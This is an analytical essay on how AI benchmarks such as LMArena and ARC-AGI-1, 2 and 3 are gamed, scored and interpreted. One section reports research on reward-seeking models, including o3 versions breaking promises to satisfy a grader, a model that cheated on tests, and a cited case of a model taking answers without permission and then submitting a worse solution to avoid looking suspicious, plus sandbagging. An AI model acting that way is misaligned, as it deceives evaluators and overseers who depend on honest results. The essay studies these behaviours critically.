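Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* on two million LMArena votes involving 243 models. Some developers had tested many unreleased variants on the site and then published only the best. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena.

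In the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants, and LMArena, which runs the site, disputed a gain of this size. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes and says that it fades as new votes come in.

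Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from the noise. The margins were about 21 points either way, so if they were the usual 95% margins, the noise had a standard deviation of about 11 points. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier example, the better of two identical copies would gain 6 points on average, and the best of 27 would gain about 22. LMArena's lower figure is plausible if each variant has more votes, because quadrupling the votes halves the noise.

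The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping a developer find a truly better variant is part of a benchmark's job. This defence is fair if "better" means that LMArena's users prefer the answers, but weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of ability.

To test how far the two can diverge, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of data from the site. They then compared each copy with a model from Meta on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from LMArena users.

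| Share of training data from LMArena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so its results are weak evidence of how people would vote on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But by Goodhart's law, such a correlation may not hold once someone trains for the test. The experiment shows that data from the site can raise one score without raising another, but not how many places a developer would gain on the live leaderboard.

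The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as a privilege for a few companies. LMArena says any developer can do it, capacity permitting, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison found that answer disappointing, because a company could still submit dozens of models and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the effect of luck on the score, but not the effect of tuning a model to voters' tastes.

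### Benchmarks with unclear targets

Aiming at a score is harder to detect when nobody has said exactly what the score is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 21.8% did not define the ability they claimed to test. Of the definitions the others gave, 47.8% were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. The reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence of construct validity, such as an argument that the tasks resembled real work, but 46.6% of the benchmarks offered none.

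Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. For the rest, readers can't directly tell how much of the top scorer's lead is luck. These percentages are approximate because they depend on reviewers' judgment. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Models that aim at the score themselves

Until recently, only developers aimed at tests. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial Goodhart out of its experiments because the models were not powerful enough to manipulate their own scores. Models can now do this, and their training may encourage it. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated one, rewards a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to work out what the grader will reward.

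An ordinary test can't distinguish these two models as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. They used training rather than the prompt to convey this information because a capable model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise a test.

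They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, before any safety training. They gave each version a task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of o3 | Breaks promise 40% of the time | 24% |
| Later version of o3 | Breaks promise 87% of the time | 9% |

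The later version followed the grader much more closely, whatever the grader rewarded. Someone who tested it only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have found it fairly trustworthy. The researchers found a similar trend across 14 coding tests, where the conflict was over harmless style choices, though it was stronger on some than others. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

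A model's motive doesn't always matter in a test of general intelligence. A model that proves a theorem to please its grader has still proved the theorem. The motive matters when the grader accepts something less than the ability being tested, because a capable model aiming for a high score will look for that loophole. It also matters if general intelligence includes doing good work when nobody is checking, as people often have to do in their jobs.

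A score-seeking model may not aim for the highest score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". An examiner who investigated only perfect scores would have missed the cheating. Developers can also make a model do badly on purpose, which Eriksson and colleagues discuss as "sandbagging". If passing a test triggers safety restrictions, developers gain when their models fail it, and the test then produces false fails, as Goodhart's law predicts.

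### The price of a test that is harder to aim at

Hiding the questions makes it harder to train on them, and Šprogar would have found it much harder to tune a learner without seeing the tests. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, and they have to trust whoever keeps them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, lost some of that trust. OpenAI had paid the research group Epoch AI to create it, and the two kept this secret until OpenAI announced o3 and advertised the model's score on the problems. OpenAI's promise not to train on them was only verbal. Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that OpenAI broke it, but other developers had no way to check. Hidden questions also don't stop a developer from trying 27 variants and keeping the luckiest, so the tester has to limit attempts too.

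Fresh questions are the best protection against luck, because a system that scored well by luck has to do it again. But questions that seem fresh can be repeats. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests they received from LMArena in December 2024 came up again, word for word, in January. An AGI test would also need people to write each new set and other people to try it, to keep the pass mark equally hard to reach. This is cheap for arithmetic problems but very expensive for two-hour interviews with experts.

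A tester can go further and rotate the kinds of task. In AGITB, this could mean replacing the shift with a rule drawn at random after the developer has submitted the system. However, scores from different years can then no longer be compared directly. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, the mix of tasks changed halfway through, and removing one of the four models at that point reordered the ranking. Rotation is especially awkward for a wager or a forecasting question, because people have to predict the verdict years ahead. Whoever writes the wager or question would need to settle in advance who chooses the new tasks and from what range.

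Using many measures makes it harder to do well by aiming at one. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the downloadable model 15th of 101 at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, a more modest result than second place on LMArena. But this works only if developers must enter the same version in every test, not a different specialized version for each. More tests also cost more to run, and requiring a system to pass all of them wrongly fails more systems.

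Hidden, fresh and rotating tests are still graded, so a model that has learned to aim for whatever graders reward can do the same on these tests. The method that Højmark and colleagues used can detect this tendency, but it requires retraining copies of the model, which an outside examiner can't do without the developer's help unless the model is open.

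## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: puzzles built against memorisation, solved without agreement that AGI had arrived

The ARC-AGI benchmarks began as an attempt to write questions that nobody could prepare for. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019, together with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a person who plays chess decently after ten games has shown more intelligence than a program that plays better but needed millions of games to learn. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn skills and solve problems it was not designed or trained for.

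This definition makes testing harder because a score measures how skilled a system is, but the tester also has to know how much practice it took, and developers rarely publish that. Chollet tried to avoid the problem with puzzles so varied that practice on one should not help with another. They require only what children know by about age four, such as how to count and what it means for one thing to be inside another.

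### The puzzles

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) describe an easy example in *PotARCin*. The grids are three cells by three. Each input row has one grey cell, and each output row is a single colour. The solver notices that the grey cells' positions and the output rows' colours vary, then compares the pairs and finds that rows with the grey cell in the same place always get the same colour. If left gives red, middle gives yellow and right gives green, a new input with grey cells on the right, the left and the left produces a green row above two red ones. There are a billion ways to fill such a grid with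 ten colours, so a random guess is almost certain to be wrong.

The examples don't strictly determine the rule. One program that generates practice versions of this puzzle extends it to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, a rule that fits the examples just as well. The test therefore depends on the solver and the puzzle's author finding the same rule natural.

Chollet says that the puzzles measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on specialised knowledge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) objects that nobody has shown ARC scores to correlate with fluid or general intelligence. The nearest evidence comes from 407 people who tried puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that followed in 2025. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that neither occupation nor experience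 with mathematics or programming clearly predicted their scores. This suggests that the puzzles don't reward specialist training, but it doesn't compare the scores with any other measure of intelligence, as convergent evidence would.

### How the scores rose

The program that won the first contest, in 2020, tried combinations of simple grid operations until one reproduced the example outputs, then applied that combination to the new input. With 100 operations, there are about a million combinations of up to three steps, which a computer can check without understanding the puzzle. The program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Most of the successful entries worked similarly, and together they solved 49%. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half of the test might reward computing power instead of reasoning.

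Making language models bigger hardly raised their scores. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet GPT-4o scored only 5%, and the best system of any kind scored about 34%. The next jump came in a 2024 contest run by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded. The winners scored 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each new puzzle before the model answers. That December, the Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

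ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but required more steps. In one of its puzzles, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a key. The solver must count the holes in each of the other shapes, find the rectangle with the same number and copy its colour. Longer rules make blind search much less practical, because if there are 100 operations to choose from at each step, every extra step multiplies the combinations by 100.

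The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize (2025), the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), and ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to November 2026.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner, program search | 20% | – | – |
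| 2024 | Contest winner, test-time training | 53.5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | 75.7% | – | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | 87.5% | – | $4,560 |
| May 2025 | Released o3, medium effort | 53% | 3% | – |
| November 2025 | Contest winner, test-time training | – | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | – | 54% | $31 |
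| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96% | 84.6% | $7.17 and $13.62 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |

Contest entries run under much tighter limits than commercial models. In 2025 they had 12 hours to solve 240 puzzles on four graphics cards, without internet access. The Foundation's grand prize requires a score of 85% under such limits, and nobody won it in 2024 or 2025.

The cost figures are rougher than the scores. The Foundation estimated the o3 preview's costs from the prices of related models and has since revised its estimates. Chollet and colleagues gave about $20,000 per puzzle for the run that the Foundation now lists at $4,560. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They attribute much of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel.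 Starting from $20,000, the fall would be about 1,700-fold.

Chollet defines efficiency by how much experience a system needs, so cost is also a poor measure of it. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, gets no training before it is given a puzzle, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It learns from very little, but only about grids. Chollet's AGI would need the same efficiency across all the skills people can learn, which one kind of puzzle can't test.

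ARC-AGI-1 no longer separates the best models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's results, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have scored exactly 98.5% since June 2026, and none has scored higher. The set has only 100 puzzles, so the models may all be failing the same one or two, perhaps because those have faulty or ambiguous answers.

### Practising for a hidden test

A developer can prepare a model for hidden puzzles without seeing them, if they closely resemble the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a method in which a model invents new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them. A program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. If the hidden puzzles use the same kinds of rule about as often as the public ones, the model will have practised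 something close to most of them.

Unlike ordinary contamination, this doesn't require a hidden puzzle to leak. It can still produce a false pass by Chollet's definition, because the skill comes from a huge amount of practice. The Foundation believes this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

The puzzles are easy to generate. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring everything inside a rectangle. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, and only 6.2% of the first versions needed correcting. The winners of the 2025 contest used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to score 24%, according to Vahdati and colleagues.

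Practice isn't always enough, though. Mondorf and colleagues trained two models from scratch on their generated puzzles, but the models averaged only 18% and 7% on the 1,600 new ones. Both were small and specialised, so a large language model might gain much more from the same practice.

The Foundation found evidence of such practice in a leading model, Gemini 3 Deep Think. The text version of the test uses the numbers 0 to 9 for colours. The Foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, and both match ARC's colour code. Assigning ten colours to ten numbers at random would get these two right about once in 90 tries, so Gemini had almost certainly learned the code in training.

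That proves less than the Foundation needs. The puzzles and their colours have been public since 2019, and a model trained on much of the web would probably pick up the colour code from articles and software. The same remark would be unsurprising from a model trained only on the public puzzles. OpenAI said that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set, which is far fewer puzzles than the millions that could be generated. The remark isn't enough to distinguish between these histories, and Chollet and colleagues concede that they can't say how much the effect raises scores.

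A tester could find out whether a model depends on the familiar colour code by shuffling the numbers, so that 3 no longer stands for green. But a model that had practised the underlying rules in many colours would pass this check. To detect that practice, the tester would need hidden puzzles of a kind that the public ones don't suggest, as *ARC-AGI-3* recommends for future benchmarks.

### Whether the models learned to reason

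The Foundation also argues that its tests detected a real advance. GPT-4o could have seen the public puzzles too, but it scored only 5%. Scores jumped when developers introduced reasoning models, which soon proved useful for programming as well. Chollet called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" but said it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

Both of the Foundation's claims can be true. A model that could only recall answers would solve the hidden puzzles only if it had practised on near copies of them. A model that can reason a little can adapt what it has practised to less similar puzzles, so real reasoning makes practice more useful. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that accuracy alone doesn't show which capability produced a success.

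In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid for 480 simple puzzles in the ARC style. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, against 73% for people. But about 28% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the point of the puzzle, compared with 8% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was a shape that lay on top of a background pattern, but o3's rule was to find the one colour missing from the first row and the first column. This rule worked on the examples but would fail whenever the shape touched the top edge.

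The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers couldn't classify the rules behind about a fifth of people's correct answers, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. People also saw pictures, while o3 got this score from text. Given pictures, o3 scored at most 29%, but it stated the right rule in about 27% of its failures. Accuracy overstated the model's abstract reasoning with text and understated it with pictures.

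In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues tested whether models could do more with a puzzle's rule than produce the output grid. A model had to write a program for the rule, tell correct examples from incorrect ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the five models' scores were 25 to 52 percentage points lower when they had to pass all five tasks than when they only had to produce the grid. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the models passed all five only 1% to 8% of the time.

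This result is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, because PotARCin requires a model to pass all five tasks. A model with an independent 87% chance on each task would pass all five only half the time, and one with a 60% chance would do so 8% of the time. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, and no group of ordinary people tried the same five tasks. The more telling result is that models often produced a correct rule and then contradicted it.

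Mondorf and colleagues found better signs of abstraction inside the models. The internal patterns for different puzzles clustered by operation, such as moving or removing objects, even when the rules differed. The most accurate model overall got 63% of the answers right, but no model solved all ten test inputs for more than 24% of the puzzles. They take this as a sign of inconsistency. Yet a model with an independent 63% chance on every input would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The successes may well have been concentrated in puzzles whose rules the model had grasped.

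Together these studies suggest that the models had a real but unreliable grasp of the rules. The models were older or smaller than GPT-6.2, so the results may understate what the best systems can now do. Practice on grid puzzles can't easily explain GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

### What "100% human" means

The Foundation lists human performance as 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that these figures measure different things, so they don't show that the newer test is easier for people. The 98% is the score of one person who tried all 100 hidden puzzles. The 100% means that at least two of the people who tried each puzzle, nine or ten on average, solved it at least in part. The Foundation left out puzzles that fewer than two people solved, so this figure would be 100% however badly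 the average person did.

A group can meet that standard even if its members are mediocre. If each of nine people has an even chance of solving a puzzle, at least two will solve it 98% of the time. Even a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve would get into the test about 26% of the time. The programs in the 2020 contest would also have scored higher if judged as a group, since the best solved 20% of the puzzles but their combined solutions covered 49%.

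The essay estimates that an average of 4.8 people solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, which the Foundation uses to score commercial models. That is 53% if nine people tried each puzzle and 48% if ten did. Chollet and colleagues report higher averages, including one of 75%, but the essay suggests that easier training puzzles may have raised at least that figure. A model that scores 54%, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Poetiq's harness, is above the human average by the essay's estimate but below it by the 75% figure.

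| Human figure | What it counts | A model that scores 54% is |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part | Below human level |
| 75% | Average success rate per puzzle | Below human level |
| 66% | Share of all attempts that succeeded | Below human level |
| 48–53% | Average success rate on the semi-private puzzles | Above human level |

GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is above the human average if ten people tried each puzzle and just below it if nine did. Writers have used both ends of the range. In December 2025, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* called a score of 75% on the public puzzles well beyond human level. A few months later, Vahdati and colleagues wrote that humans had near-perfect accuracy on every version of the test.

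The average human score is the right figure for judging whether a model matches a typical person, but this average is probably too low. The Foundation counted any look longer than five seconds as an attempt, so people who skipped a hard puzzle after that were counted as failing it. They had a reason to skip, because they had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each puzzle they solved. Testers could get a better baseline by giving each person a fixed set of puzzles, enough time and a reward for accuracy, then reporting the spread of individual scores. They could then say what share of people a model had beaten.

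The essay also suggested that some puzzles might have several valid answers, and predicted that no system would score above 95%. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, which is above that limit and every human average in the table, but below the "100%" that no individual is known to have scored.

### A new test after each pass

When o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that this test and ARC-AGI-3 could clearly remind people that leading models were not close to AGI. By September 2026 models had mastered both tests, but the ARC Prize Foundation still did not declare that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* repeated that saturating the newest benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and said the Foundation was exploring tests of open-ended innovation.

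The Foundation had never offered a pass as proof of AGI, though releasing new versions can look like moving the goalposts. It says the series measures the remaining gap between AI and people, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls "definitionally a moving target". Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, each new version is another attempt to find such tasks.

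ARC-AGI-2 also addressed known faults in ARC-AGI-1, and work on it began in late 2021, three years before o3's high score. The first test was vulnerable to brute force. Its contests had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles for four years and revealed about 10,000 scores on them, which could have helped entrants tune their programs. Replacing a test to fix such faults improves the measure, regardless of which systems have passed the old version.

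The Foundation's defence, however, means that the series can never show that a system is general, because a low score counts against the system but a high score only leads to another test. A general system could keep failing as long as designers can find some task that it does badly and people do easily. People could keep failing too, if designers chose only tasks that machines do easily and people do badly.

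How long each version lasted gives a rough idea of how fast the gap is closing. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 reached 87.5%. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months before Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it. But those times also depend on how hard developers worked on each test.

Chollet's criterion could produce a positive verdict if the Foundation fixed its terms in advance. It would need to specify how many designers may look for new tasks and for how long, what share of ordinary people must solve a task for it to count as easy, and how low a model must score for the task to count as hard. If the designers then found no task that met these terms, the model would pass. Without such terms, a failure to find new tasks could always mean that nobody had looked hard enough.

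## ARC-AGI-3: how a scoring formula sets the strictness

The Foundation's third benchmark replaced puzzles with games. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 of them, each with at least six levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to learn by playing. In the game tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and patrols. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

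Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 for its contest. It never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

The Foundation measures how efficiently a player acquires a skill by counting the moves it makes in an unfamiliar game. Fewer moves earn a higher score. Only moves that affect the game count, so a system can spend any amount of time and money on computing between them without lowering its score. This makes the test strict about moves but lenient about computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, according to ARC Prize, which paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried.

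### The formula, step by step

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains the calculation. Each level has a human baseline, the number of actions that a reference player needed. For every level that a system completes, the tester divides this baseline by the system's own number of actions and squares the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

| AI's actions, compared with the baseline | Level score |
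|---|---|
| The same | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| Twice as many | 25% |
| Five times as many | 4% |
| Ten times as many | 1% |

A system that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. A level that it doesn't complete scores zero.

The tester then averages the level scores within each game, weighting each level by its number. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21, so the last level counts for 6/21, or 29%, and the first level, a tutorial, for less than 5%. The Foundation gives the tutorial so little weight because a player can sometimes clear it by luck.

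Players have to clear the levels in order, and the weights limit the score of anyone who gets stuck, however few moves they used. A player who clears four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%, on that game, and one who clears five of six can score at most 15/21, or about 71%. The final score is the unweighted average over all the games.

Together these steps can turn a decent performance into a low score. Suppose a system clears only the first four levels of a six-level game. It matches the baseline number of moves on levels 1 and 2 and uses twice as many on levels 3 and 4. It has cleared two thirds of the game, but its score is (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/21, or about 23%.

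### The objections of March 2026

Critics attacked the formula as soon as the benchmark came out, beginning with its baseline. At that time, the baseline was the second-best performance on each level among the ten or so people who had tried the game. The second-best player could be a different person on each level, so a system had to match a composite of several people's good performances. One critic calculated that a median player who solved 60% of the levels, using one and a half times as many moves as the baseline, would score only about 27%.

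Chollet replied that the testers were ordinary members of the public, many unemployed or underemployed, and that even the best of them took far more moves than an ideal first attempt would. His reply shows that a capable system could reach the baseline, but it doesn't answer the complaint that most people would fall short of it.

The critics also disliked the squaring, because it reduces the credit for partial success. The Foundation replies in *ARC-AGI-3* that without it a system could use twice the human's moves and still get 50%, so the score would hardly separate near-human play from much worse play. Squaring also penalises systems that try everything until something works. It is reasonable, but it makes the score hard to interpret. A score of 25% could come from a system that finished every game with twice the human's moves, or from one that played a quarter of the games perfectly and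 completed no levels in the rest. The Foundation could solve this by publishing the share of levels completed with every score.

A third complaint was that the Foundation stops a run when a system has used five times the human's moves on a level. The Foundation does this to save money, since testing one model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%.

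That is true of the level itself, but the system also loses its chance to play the later ones. Suppose it needs six times the human's moves to understand the first level of a six-level game, then matches the baseline on the other five. It would score 95% without the cutoff, but zero if the run ends there. Such a system is quite realistic, since the Foundation's later study of GPT-6 Astra found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's rules. Human testers instead had a time limit of 20 minutes a game, with some leeway.

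The last objection was about the test conditions. The official prompt was little more than "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The official leaderboard also excluded harnesses, although most people who use models for long tasks use a harness. The Foundation answered that its human testers had received no training or strategy either. It also said that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games, and that it wanted to measure only the model's intelligence.

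The Foundation's evidence came partly from a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on three public games. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of tr87, but it scored 0% on another game, bp35, with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three, so the harness did carry over to at least one unseen game. The result also shows that Opus 4.6 could play tr87 well with the right software around it.

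### What the April revision changed

The Foundation accepted part of the first objection within weeks. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced two changes to the formula. The baseline moved from the second-best player on each level to the median of the players who completed it, and the cap on a level's score rose from 100% to 115%.

The first change was made because one person's lucky run could set a standard that others had no fair chance of meeting. On at least one level, a player who made the wrong choice early on could no longer finish in the minimum number of moves. The second change was made because a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score below 100%. According to the Foundation, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems.

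Moving the baseline from the second-best player to the median changed the score by only half a point because the two are often the same person on the hardest levels. If two or three people complete a level, the Foundation's median is the second-best of them. If four or five complete it, the median is the third-best. The baseline moves furthest on early levels, which most players clear and which count least. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people completed the final level, which has the most weight, so its baseline didn't move.

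The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck. Twelve people tried the game sp80 and two finished it, so the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of those two. A system that matches that baseline has done better than ten of the twelve.

The higher cap lets a system make up for a slow level by being quick on others, but the Foundation's documents differ on how the cap works. The scoring rules limit the score for a level to 1.15. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which allows a score of 1.32. If a system earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game, it can still get 100% for the game while using more moves than the baseline on the last level, up to 26% more under the scoring rules and 127% more under the paper's formula.

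A perfect score no longer guarantees that a system matched the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize still describes it that way.

### How an ordinary participant would score

The Foundation also published 342 recordings of people playing the public games. The players finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players finished r11l, while six of twelve finished tr87 and two of twelve finished sp80. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished.

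The next table shows how far the ten best players got in tr87 and sp80, which have six levels each, and the highest score the formula would allow them.

| Levels cleared | Highest possible score | Players in tr87 | Players in sp80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 71% | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 48% | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 3 |

The two middle players of the twelve in sp80 cleared two levels each, so neither could have scored more than 14%. Even if every player had matched the baseline on each level they cleared, the average for all twelve would have been at most 35%. Real scores would be lower, because a player who needs twice the baseline's moves gets only a quarter of the credit.

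OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI was defending its own model's score and so had an interest in a low human figure, but 48% is plausible because people finished 42% of their games and got partway through many others.

People could probably do better than this. The Foundation paid them $5 for each game they finished and nothing extra for using fewer moves. Across all the games it tested, unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, so many people seem to have given up long before the time limit. It is also unclear how well people do on the hidden games that decide a model's official score. In April the Foundation described the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the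 public games as harder than the semi-private set.

The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is based on a requirement that at least two members of the public complete every level of each game on their first try, a rule much like ARC-AGI-2's. The Foundation tried out 414 candidate games and revised or dropped those that were too hard. The human results do show that no game requires special training, so a system's failure can't be excused by calling the task impossible.

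It doesn't mean any one person can finish all the games, or that people average 100%. A typical participant tried about nine games and on average would have failed more than half of them.

Whether 100% is too strict a pass mark depends on the definition of AGI. The Foundation defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. If "a human" means somebody who turns out to be good at the skill, the pass mark is about right. If AGI only has to match the breadth of one ordinary person, a 100% pass mark would wrongly fail nearly everyone in the study.

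### Why the first scores were below 1%

At the launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%.

Because of the formula, the score alone doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 achieved. Assuming the revised formula and six levels in each game, 0.5% could mean that the model matched the baseline's efficiency on three levels of a single game, less than 1% of all levels, and cleared no others. It could also mean that the model cleared about 30% of all levels, as slowly as the cutoff allows. The formula may have made a poor result look much worse. But the model failed at least 70% of the levels under any interpretation of the score, so the formula can't be the main reason for the low score.

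The Foundation blamed the models' reasoning. It studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, two slightly later models that also scored below 1%, and found three recurring kinds of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

This analysis led OpenAI to examine the test conditions more closely, and it found that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see a record of its moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest part. The official test had ruled out harnesses, but this software was itself a harness that limited what the model could remember.

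OpenAI then ran its model GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own products. One preserves the model's reasoning between moves, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The original settings had hidden much of the model's ability, though its new score was still below OpenAI's estimate for people.

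Chollet accepted the point in part. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports him saying that general settings available to every customer were legitimate, but harnesses made for the benchmark were not. The Foundation now reports one score for each of two setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations.

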